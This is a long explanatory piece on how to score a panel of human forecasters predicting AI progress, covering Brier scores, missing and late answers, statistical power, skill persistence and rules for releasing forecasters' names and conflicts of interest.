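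Forecasters' scores can be compared only if enough forecasters answer overlapping sets of questions. Epoch AI reports that ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people, uses a difficulty-adjusted version of the Brier Index. The adjustment is needed because the benchmark constantly adds new questions, so forecasters answer different sets.

An AI panel has to let people skip questions, so the organiser must decide how to score the ones they skip. If the organiser averages only the questions each forecaster answered, someone can rank first by answering just three questions she feels sure about. If she beats the panel by an average of 0.10 on those three and the organiser gives her the panel's average score on the other 17, her lead falls to 0.015. That seems fairer, although an employee who skips questions about her own company for legal reasons will also be pulled towards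 the average.

When a forecaster skips a question, the organiser should fill the gap with the average of the other forecasters' scores, not the score of their average forecast. If a panel is split evenly between 10% and 90%, the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25, but the individual scores average 0.41. Filling the gap with 0.25, the better score, would reward people for skipping the questions on which the panel disagrees most.

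Late answers raise a related problem in tournaments where people can update their forecasts. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that the usual Brier score averages a person's daily errors from their first forecast onwards, so people can improve their scores by waiting. Suppose a question is open for ten days and resolves yes. Forecaster 17 says 60% for five days and then 90%, and scores 0.085. Forecaster 23 waits five days, says 90%, and gets a better score of 0.01.

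Some studies fill the missing days with the group's average forecast. If that average was 50%, forecaster 23 gets 0.13 and falls behind. Schuler and colleagues argue that forecasters can still gain a little by waiting, because the group's average usually improves with time. They also think errors should count for more as the deadline approaches and the question gets easier. They compared several scoring rules on data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions in a four-year geopolitical tournament. They prefer a Brier score whose weights rise steadily over time, partly because superforecasters do better on it than on the alternatives.

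One argument for giving later forecasts more weight is that someone who is accurate early and inaccurate late was probably lucky. That makes sense if the aim is to identify skill. But a government that wants early warning of dangerous AI capabilities would have less use for a forecaster who is accurate only in the last week, so an organiser with that aim might reasonably weight every day equally.

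Most expert panels collect one answer per person, so news can divide the panel into people who answered before it and people who answered after it, as METR's result for Mythos did. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the outcome, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The organiser can score the two groups separately, but on a panel of 40 one group might have only six or seven people. It would be better to keep the survey open for only a few days and let everyone revise their forecasts if something important happens in that time.

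### How little 20 questions prove

Suppose forecaster 17 is better than forecaster 23, and her Brier score will average 0.02 lower in the long run. This is a realistic gap. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute gives superforecasters a Brier Index of 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%, which corresponds to a Brier score gap of roughly 0.017.

On any one question, luck matters much more than this. Assume that the difference between the two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the average difference after n questions is:

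standard error = 0.15 / √n

After 20 questions, the standard error of the difference between two forecasters' average scores is 0.034, which is larger than the 0.02 difference the organiser is trying to detect. If the true difference is 0.02, the worse forecaster would be ahead about 28% of the time.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A difference of 0.02 reaches this threshold after (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216 questions, or about 11 years at 20 questions a year. Even then, if the true difference is 0.02, the organiser has only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the observed difference will fall below 0.02 half the time. An 80% chance would take about 441 questions, or 22 years.

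Luck is even easier to mistake for skill when everyone is compared at once. If all 40 members of a panel were equally good, the best score after 20 independent questions would typically beat the panel's average by about 0.05, which is two and a half times the real difference between forecasters 17 and 23. About one of the 40 would also appear significantly better than average at the usual threshold.

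In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined whether the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 could beat the prediction-market prices they were given. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 had done worse than the price. None had done significantly better after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which is far too generous for AI. When one strong model raises many benchmark scores at once, someone who generally expects fast progress will do well on all of them. If the differences between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of r between any two questions, then n questions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

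effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, 20 questions provide only as much information as 4.2 independent ones, and 216 provide as much as 4.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, or five, however many questions the organiser adds. The standard error therefore never falls below 0.067, so a difference of 0.02 could never be statistically significant.

This is the worst case, because it assumes that questions ten years apart are as closely related as questions from the same week. If questions are correlated within each year but not between years, the panel gains about 4.2 effective questions a year and would need a little over 50 years to reach 216. The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, but an organiser can estimate the actual value from the panel's own data after a few rounds.

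Varying the questions would help more than adding similar ones. If most questions were about absolute scores, the scoring would tend to reward forecasters repeatedly for being right about the overall pace of progress that year. Questions about which of two companies will lead a benchmark, or whether AI will improve more at mathematics than at computer use, depend less on that pace.

### Whether good forecasters stay good

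The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project. It identified superforecasters solely by their rank at the end of each season, which lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Schuler and colleagues note that the top 2% of forecasters remained more accurate than the others for three years in a row. If their ranks had been mostly due to luck, these forecasters should have fallen back towards the average the following season.

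The project helped its superforecasters somewhat in staying ahead by putting them together in elite teams. Schuler and colleagues cite research linking such teams to greater accuracy. But teamwork is unlikely to explain the whole lead, and the result is good evidence that rankings based on a hundred questions can identify real skill at geopolitical forecasting.

An AI panel with 20 questions a year would need five years to ask as many questions as one of those seasons, and its results would be less reliable because the questions are correlated. Suppose that forecasters' true long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.02, and that one person beats the panel by 0.05 over 20 questions. If the questions are independent, the best guess is that she will beat it by about 0.02 the next year. If they have a correlation of 0.2, the best guess is less than 0.01, because most of her lead came from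 luck or from a view about the pace of progress that happened to suit that year.

Success at geopolitical questions does not guarantee success at questions about AI. The clearest example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved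 by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on four benchmarks:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
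| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists made larger errors on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Overall, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. An organiser who combined all the questions into one score would conclude that the groups were about equally good and miss that the specialists were better on AI.

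Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants didn't beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

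The institute then compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore gave policymakers no way to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe.

That doesn't show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant. The participants were all specialists or proven forecasters, so the tournament couldn't show whether very poor forecasters hold different views. Luck also had a large effect on their scores. Suppose the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk was 0.3, but lasting skill accounted for only an eighth of the variation in scores, roughly as in the example with correlated questions. The observed correlation would then be about 0.11. With 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15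 in either direction, so the institute would probably have missed it.

Even a perfect measure of short-run skill might not settle long-run disagreements, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark results but disagree about how much those results reveal about AGI. Epoch AI thinks this is the main difference between Eli Lifland, who at the time expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Questions about revenue, employment or how much AI speeds up research would get closer to their disagreement than questions about another mathematics test.

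More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. With Bostrom as the judge, it is clear who decides the answer, but forecasters also had to predict how he would use the term "AGI".

Some researchers have suggested scoring forecasts before the outcomes are known. In a talk, Himmelstein examines proxy scores, which measure how close each forecast is to the crowd's. These might help an organiser spot careless answers early. Publishing them under people's names would be risky, because the surest way to get a good proxy score is to agree with everyone else.

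### Presenting a score

A rank alone gives readers almost none of the information they need. With 20 questions, the difference between third and twelfth place may be entirely luck, and publishing ranks gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. An entry for forecaster 17 might instead look like this:

> The forecaster answered 18 of 20 questions. Their average Brier score was 0.17, which is 0.02 better than the panel's 0.19 on the same questions. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.08 worse to 0.12 better. A simple trend forecast scored 0.18.

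The interval assumes the same amount of luck as before and a correlation of 0.2 between questions. If the organiser treated the questions as independent, the interval would run from 0.03 worse to 0.07 better and look much more informative than it should. Neither interval rules out that forecaster 17 is worse than average.

An organiser with real data could get a rough interval by the method METR uses for its time horizons. METR repeatedly samples task families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and measures how much the result varies. The organiser could sample topics, then questions within each topic. This would account for similarity between questions on the same topic, such as mathematics, but not for a year in which AI progressed unusually fast on every topic, so the interval would still be too narrow.

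The scoring includes a simple trend forecast for comparison because a forecaster can get a good score on easy questions. If 16 of 20 questions resolve yes, someone who answers 80% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16 without distinguishing between the questions. The organiser should write down the simple forecasts before the questions open, because afterwards one can always find a trend line that would have done well. The comparison should also include the panel's median, though few individuals will beat it.

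Separate scores for benchmarks, revenue and risk would show where each forecaster is strongest, but each score would rest on even fewer questions. With a panel of this size, it is probably more useful to show every forecast next to its outcome, with the exact wording of the question and the date of the answer. Readers can then see whether forecaster 17 made one very large mistake or was slightly too optimistic all year, which they can't tell from an average of 0.17.

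## Whether, when and how to release the names

A minister choosing an adviser needs the forecasters' names rather than codes. But promising to reveal the names can change who joins the panel and what they are willing to write, so the organiser has to set the rule for releasing them before recruiting anyone.

### The case for never releasing them

Permanent anonymity, which the Philadelphia Fed uses to encourage candour, also helps recruit forecasters. In *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the economist Robin Hanson expected that most academics would "demand high prices" to take part publicly in a contest that scored their accuracy.

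Some of the best forecasters may refuse. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias suggested that they are the least sure of themselves and so the most reluctant to be scored, while overconfident people may not mind. This is only a guess, and it would be hard to test with a panel that named everyone, because people who stayed away would leave no forecasts.

Anonymity may matter most for views that sound strange. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of conscious computers, asked experts to guess their own group's median answer to a question about timing. Experts in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but the actual median was 50%. The paper suggests that professional pressure might stop people from voicing short timelines, making such views seem rarer than they are. It also suggests that people with short timelines may have been more likely to take the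 survey.

Labeling each person's forecasts with a code can give readers much of what they want without revealing names. Money and Banking's *Connect the Dots* proposes that the Federal Reserve link each policymaker's interest-rate dot to the same person's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth, without naming anyone. Readers could then see whether someone who wants higher rates also expects high inflation.

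But permanent anonymity also protects people who forecast in bad faith. Brasil de Fato's *Copom usa dados sob suspeita de manipulação* (2024) reported suspicions that one or more banks had deliberately exaggerated their forecasts in Focus, a survey run by Brazil's central bank. The central bank's rate-setting committee had used the survey to justify ending a series of interest-rate cuts. The newspaper thought a bank that had exaggerated might rank near the bottom for accuracy, so it asked for the full ranking, but the central bank refused. A low rank wouldn't have proved manipulation, but journalists could have used it to decide which banks to investigate. An AI panel could face the same suspicion if some members owned shares in companies whose revenue they were forecasting.

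### The case for naming people at once

A name is most useful to readers while the forecast still matters. If someone gives an 80% chance that OpenAI will lead a benchmark in December, readers will want to know now whether that person works for OpenAI or has invested in a rival. The economics blog New Monetarism (2016) called for names on the Fed's dots so that people would "know who to ask which questions". A named forecaster can explain her reasoning, and others can challenge it, before anyone acts on the forecast.

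*Improving The Fed's Dots*, by Olson and Wessel, collected proposals from people who follow the Fed, including one to name the policymaker behind each dot. Supporters thought this would make policymakers accountable, force them to think harder about their forecasts, and show how each person's views changed.

The argument about timing is stronger for AI because a warning can go out of date in months. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* calls on AI companies to share more information about their models, including forecasts. It quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks companies should tell the public about new capabilities closer to when they notice them. His point applies to individuals too. If an employee forecasts that a model will soon help novices make biological weapons, a regulator would want to know immediately how well placed that person is to know.

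Fed policymakers worried that attaching names to their forecasts would complicate their internal debate. Olson and Wessel explain that the public would probably look only at the chair's forecast and treat each later decision as a win or loss for the chair. If the head of a leading laboratory joined a panel of 40, journalists would probably treat her forecast the same way. For this reason, and because recruiting people is difficult, immediate naming suits forecasters who already publish under their own names better than it suits laboratory employees.

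### What a delay can and can't do

A delay is meant to spare forecasters this attention and still give the public their records, but it could fail at both. Some readers will try to work out the names before the official release. Continuum Economics' *Putting Names to the FOMC Dots* (July 2025), a piece of commercial research, estimated which policymaker was behind each of the Fed's 19 dots, although only two had clearly signalled theirs. A distant release date also doesn't necessarily make people candid, as the Fed's policymakers showed when they became more cautious after 1993.

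Releasing names late also works only if people still care how accurate the forecasts were. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), Hanson argued that recording people's accuracy isn't enough unless society respects the records and thinks less of people who do badly. That is harder to achieve when the forecasts are about models that nobody uses any more.

A short delay still seems the best choice for questions that resolve within a year. The outcome is known when the name appears, and the record is recent enough to help readers judge the person's next forecast. For ten-year questions, every release rule has a serious drawback.

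### Choosing a release rule

Suppose a panel forecasts in January 2027 whether any AI system will pass a certain benchmark score by the end of 2027, and whether AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2036.

| When or how names come out | One-year question | Ten-year question |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date, two years after the survey | About a year after the outcome | About eight years before the deadline |
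| When each question resolves | With the outcome | Perhaps in 2030 if the answer is yes, but not until 2037 if it is no |
| Once a forecaster has 20 resolved questions | After one year, if she answers all 20 | Possibly while the question is still open, because her short-range answers count |
| With scores but not forecasts | Readers learn who did well, but not what they said | Nobody has a score until the question resolves |
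| To a restricted audience | Officials can choose advisers without exposing them publicly | Officials can weigh forecasters' interests while the forecast still matters |

A fixed two-year delay works for the benchmark question, although it is longer than necessary. On the ten-year question, forecasters would be named while they could still be embarrassed and before anyone could prove them right. Someone who gave a 60% chance of full automation might have to defend that forecast to a sceptical employer in 2029.

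Waiting until 2037 avoids this, but by then the record may have little practical use. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. If they keep improving, few people in 2037 will choose a human adviser because of a forecast from 2027. Human records might stay useful longer on conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime, because AI systems did significantly worse on those when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post.

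Releasing names as each question resolves favours people who expect fast progress, even though it seems fairer. A question about whether something will happen by 2036 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. For the first nine years, the only ten-year forecasts with names attached would therefore be about things that had happened, where higher probabilities score better.

Forecasters could also respond to this timing. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that people may not report honestly if they value distant rewards less than immediate ones and the organiser evaluates forecasts only after the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research will be automated by the deadline. She expects her Brier score after about three years if it happens and after ten if it doesn't. If each year of waiting makes a score matter 10% less to her, the two scores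 have weights of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. She therefore chooses her report p to minimise

0.3 × 0.73 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × 0.35 × p²

Her best choice is to say about 47%, well above the 30% she believes. If the organiser released all the names and scores on one date, regardless of the outcome, the weights would be equal and she would do best to say 30%.

Requiring a minimum number of resolved questions protects forecasters from being judged on one unlucky answer. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Top Forecasters* (2025) leaderboards rank people's accuracy only if they have made at least ten numeric forecasts with known results across at least five studies. If a panel used such a minimum to decide when to name people, a forecaster could avoid being named by skipping questions, and a panel with mostly long-range questions might take many years to reach the minimum. It makes more sense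 to use the minimum to decide whose score to publish, and to name everyone on a fixed date.

Banco Central do Brasil, the country's central bank, publishes names and scores without the underlying forecasts. Its *Focus Top 5 Anual* (2026) lists the most accurate institutions for each variable. Banco Santander ranked first in short-term inflation forecasting for 2025, with a score of 8.72. Eleven institutions tied for third in forecasting the central bank's interest rate, so that top-five list had 13 names.

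This rule doesn't work if the organiser has already published everyone's forecasts under codes. Anyone could calculate the score for each code and find the one that matches a named person's score, which would reveal all of her forecasts. To prevent this, the organiser would have to keep the individual forecasts private, and then outsiders couldn't check the scores.

Showing the names only to a restricted audience is most attractive for ten-year questions, since a government could learn years before the public who expects a disaster and what they might gain by saying so. But some forecasters will worry about that audience most. A laboratory employee might not want a regulator to know that she expects her company's next model to be dangerous. The public would also have to trust the officials' judgement of who had forecast well.

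### Why forecasters can't choose after seeing their scores

Suppose 40 people answer 20 yes/no questions by tossing a coin, and each question is equally likely to resolve either way. The chance that any one of them gets at least 14 right is

[C(20, 14) + C(20, 15) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ = 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 5.8%

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k answers right. On average, 40 × 0.058 ≈ 2.3 of them will do this well, and there is a 91% chance that at least one will. If only these people step forward, the public sees two or three forecasters who were right about 72% of the time. They have no skill at all, and should expect to get ten of the next 20 questions right.

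Gardner complains in *Judging the Prognosticators* that a single success can make an unknown pundit rich and famous. The online essay *Forecasting is a responsibility* compares publishing forecasts to buying a lottery ticket. If naming is optional, forecasters can seek that success without risking their reputations, because those who do badly can stay anonymous.

Voluntary naming can also harm the forecasters who stay anonymous. If the panel's membership is public and three people reveal their scores, readers may assume that the other 37 did badly. Some of the 37 may then feel they have to reveal mediocre scores so that readers don't assume they did worse, even though the organiser told them that naming was voluntary.

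An organiser can create a similar problem by naming only the winners. When Brazil's central bank refused to release its full ranking, it told Brasil de Fato that the institutions had agreed to let it publish the top five but not everyone's results. The bank was right to keep its promise, but it could have asked for broader consent at the start.

*Podium*, a ranking of fiscal forecasts on the Brazilian government's website, does slightly better because it gives the average error of the institutions outside the top five, which it doesn't name. The best institution's forecasts of federal tax revenue for the first half of 2026 were off by 1.23%, compared with an average of 7.11% for the unnamed institutions (*Podium*, 2026). But readers can't tell whether most of the unnamed institutions were far off or a few very inaccurate forecasts raised the average.

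An organiser can avoid most of this by having everyone agree, before they answer any questions, to be named later, and then publishing all the scores. In the coin-tossing example, readers would see about two people with at least 14 right answers, about two with six or fewer, and about 35 in between, which is what luck alone would produce. If ten people had got at least 14 right, readers would have better reason to suspect skill, though people who share one correct view about the pace of AI can all do well.

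If some forecasters have to stay unnamed, the organiser should say how many and keep their scores in the published distribution. Withholding names protects a group better than a single person, because if 39 of 40 forecasters are named, anyone with the membership list can work out who the last score belongs to.

### Withdrawal, job changes and the right to reply

A forecaster who agrees to be named may still be able to withdraw consent later under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 7 requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, although a withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. Under Article 17, people who withdraw consent can generally have their data erased if consent was the only legal ground for using it.

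Instead of consent, an organiser might rely on another legal ground, its legitimate interest in publishing a complete record. Forecasters could object, and the organiser would then have to show compelling reasons to continue. The law also has exceptions to erasure for freedom of expression, and for research that erasure would seriously impair. Before recruiting, the organiser needs a lawyer's advice on whether a forecasting panel qualifies, because it would be unfair, and probably unlawful, to ask for consent and then switch to another ground when someone withdraws it.

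If the organiser has to honour a withdrawal, the custodian can delete the link between the person's name and code. The forecasts can then stay in the overall results, as long as nobody can identify the forecaster from them. The organiser should also report how many people withdrew, and how many did so after learning their scores.

Forecasters may change jobs before they are named. Suppose an academic gives OpenAI a 30% chance of leading a benchmark, then joins OpenAI six months later. If the organiser lists only her current employer, readers may think an insider doubted the company. The organiser should list her employer at the time of the forecast and note the later move. Her new employer may dislike the forecast, but a job change shouldn't delay naming, because that would give people with bad scores another reason to ask for a delay.

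Forecasters should be able to check their records before the public sees them. An apparent earlier version of *Podium* ranked an institution called BWGI fifth for its forecasts of government spending. In the corrected version, Kinitro Capital is fifth and BWGI isn't in the top five. A forecaster could lose a client or a promotion over an error like this, and many readers of the first version will never see the correction.

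A forecaster should also be able to publish a short reply beside her record. She might explain that she understood the question differently, or that a benchmark changed after she answered. The reply shouldn't alter the forecast or the score, and the organiser should publish it even if it sounds like an excuse.

### Interests that readers need to know before the names

Journalists often disclose their conflicts of interest beside their work. Transformer, for example, has disclosed in an article that its main funder employs someone quoted there, and that the author's partner works at Google DeepMind. A forecaster who is still anonymous can't do this, because such details would probably identify her. But readers may misread the whole panel's results if they don't know how many panellists own shares in AI companies.

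In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) propose publishing only the number of experts whose interests favour each answer. In their model, each expert submits a sealed yes/no report under her own name. Her interests favour one answer, her evidence may favour the other, and she loses something if she reports against her interests. After the outcome is known, readers judge her ability.

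If readers know an expert's particular conflict of interest, they partly excuse a report that matches it, because they expected it from her. This weakens her reason to follow the evidence. If readers know only that 20 of 40 experts have interests that favour yes, and 21 say yes, they can tell that somebody went against their interests, but not who. In large panels where almost everyone still reports what suits them, publishing each person's conflict gives experts the weakest reputational reward for following the evidence. The reward is four times as strong if all conflicts stay secret, and five times as strong if only the number of experts with interests on each side is public. If the experts behave the same way in both cases, that number tells readers as much about the right answer as the full list would.

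Nobody appears to have tested this on a real panel, and the model assumes that readers can't learn each expert's interests in other ways. Lukyanov and Salakhov acknowledge that a count can't hide conflicts that people's affiliations already reveal. Once an AI panel's names are out, most employers will be easy to look up, so hiding employers would achieve little. Until then, the count helps readers interpret the forecasts while keeping the forecasters hard to identify.

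It should also be specific to each question, as they recommend. Someone with shares in Anthropic has an obvious interest in a question about the company's revenue, but perhaps none in a question about whether a Chinese or an American open-weight model will score higher.

### A specimen policy for a panel of 40

This policy is for a panel that answers 20 one-year questions and three ten-year questions in January 2027.

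1. The organiser will publish every forecaster's name beside her one-year forecasts on 30 June 2028. This leaves six months after the questions' deadline for late results and corrections, and the forecasts will still be recent enough to be useful. The names come out even if a question is still in dispute, so that nobody can postpone them by arguing about a resolution.

2. Forecasters agree to be named before they see the questions, and can't opt in or out once scoring begins. Otherwise the public might mostly see the lucky ones.

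3. Until the names come out, the one-year forecasts appear under codes that change every year. Readers can check each record early, and the names for 2027 won't reveal who made the forecasts for 2028.

4. The ten-year forecasts appear under separate codes, and the organiser will publish all the names behind them on 30 June 2037. Releasing the one-year names therefore won't expose anyone's long-range views, and early "yes" answers won't give anyone early credit. In 2032, after five years of one-year questions, the custodian will publish the median ten-year forecasts of the more accurate half of the panel and of the less accurate half. This gives readers some benefit from the records long before 2037, although luck will still affect who is in each half.

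5. Forecasters privately declare their employer, funding and investments, and any close relative's job at an AI company. For each question, the organiser publishes how many people stand to gain from each answer, but only after the survey closes, so that nobody can adjust a forecast to fit the count. The individual declarations come out with the names, when readers will want to compare them with the forecasts, but details about relatives are left general to protect their privacy.

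6. Each record shows the forecaster's employer on the day she answered and any later move. Changing jobs doesn't change the release date, because readers need to know what she knew and stood to gain at the time.

7. Forecasters can stop at any time, but the organiser will still name them on the forecasts they have made. If the law entitles someone to withdraw, the custodian deletes the link to her name and keeps her forecasts in the overall results where the law allows. This prevents bad scores from disappearing with the people who earned them.

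8. A forecaster who faces a serious threat to her safety or a lawsuit can ask to stay unnamed. The custodian decides without seeing her score, so that a bad score can't become the real reason for an exception.

9. Forecasters receive their draft records on 31 March 2028. They have 30 days to report errors and can add a reply of up to 200 words. The organiser then has two months to fix mistakes before anyone else sees them.

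10. The organiser lists the forecasters alphabetically, with every forecast, a margin of error beside each score, the full distribution of scores and the number of people who stayed unnamed. A ranked list would encourage exaggeration and make small differences look meaningful.
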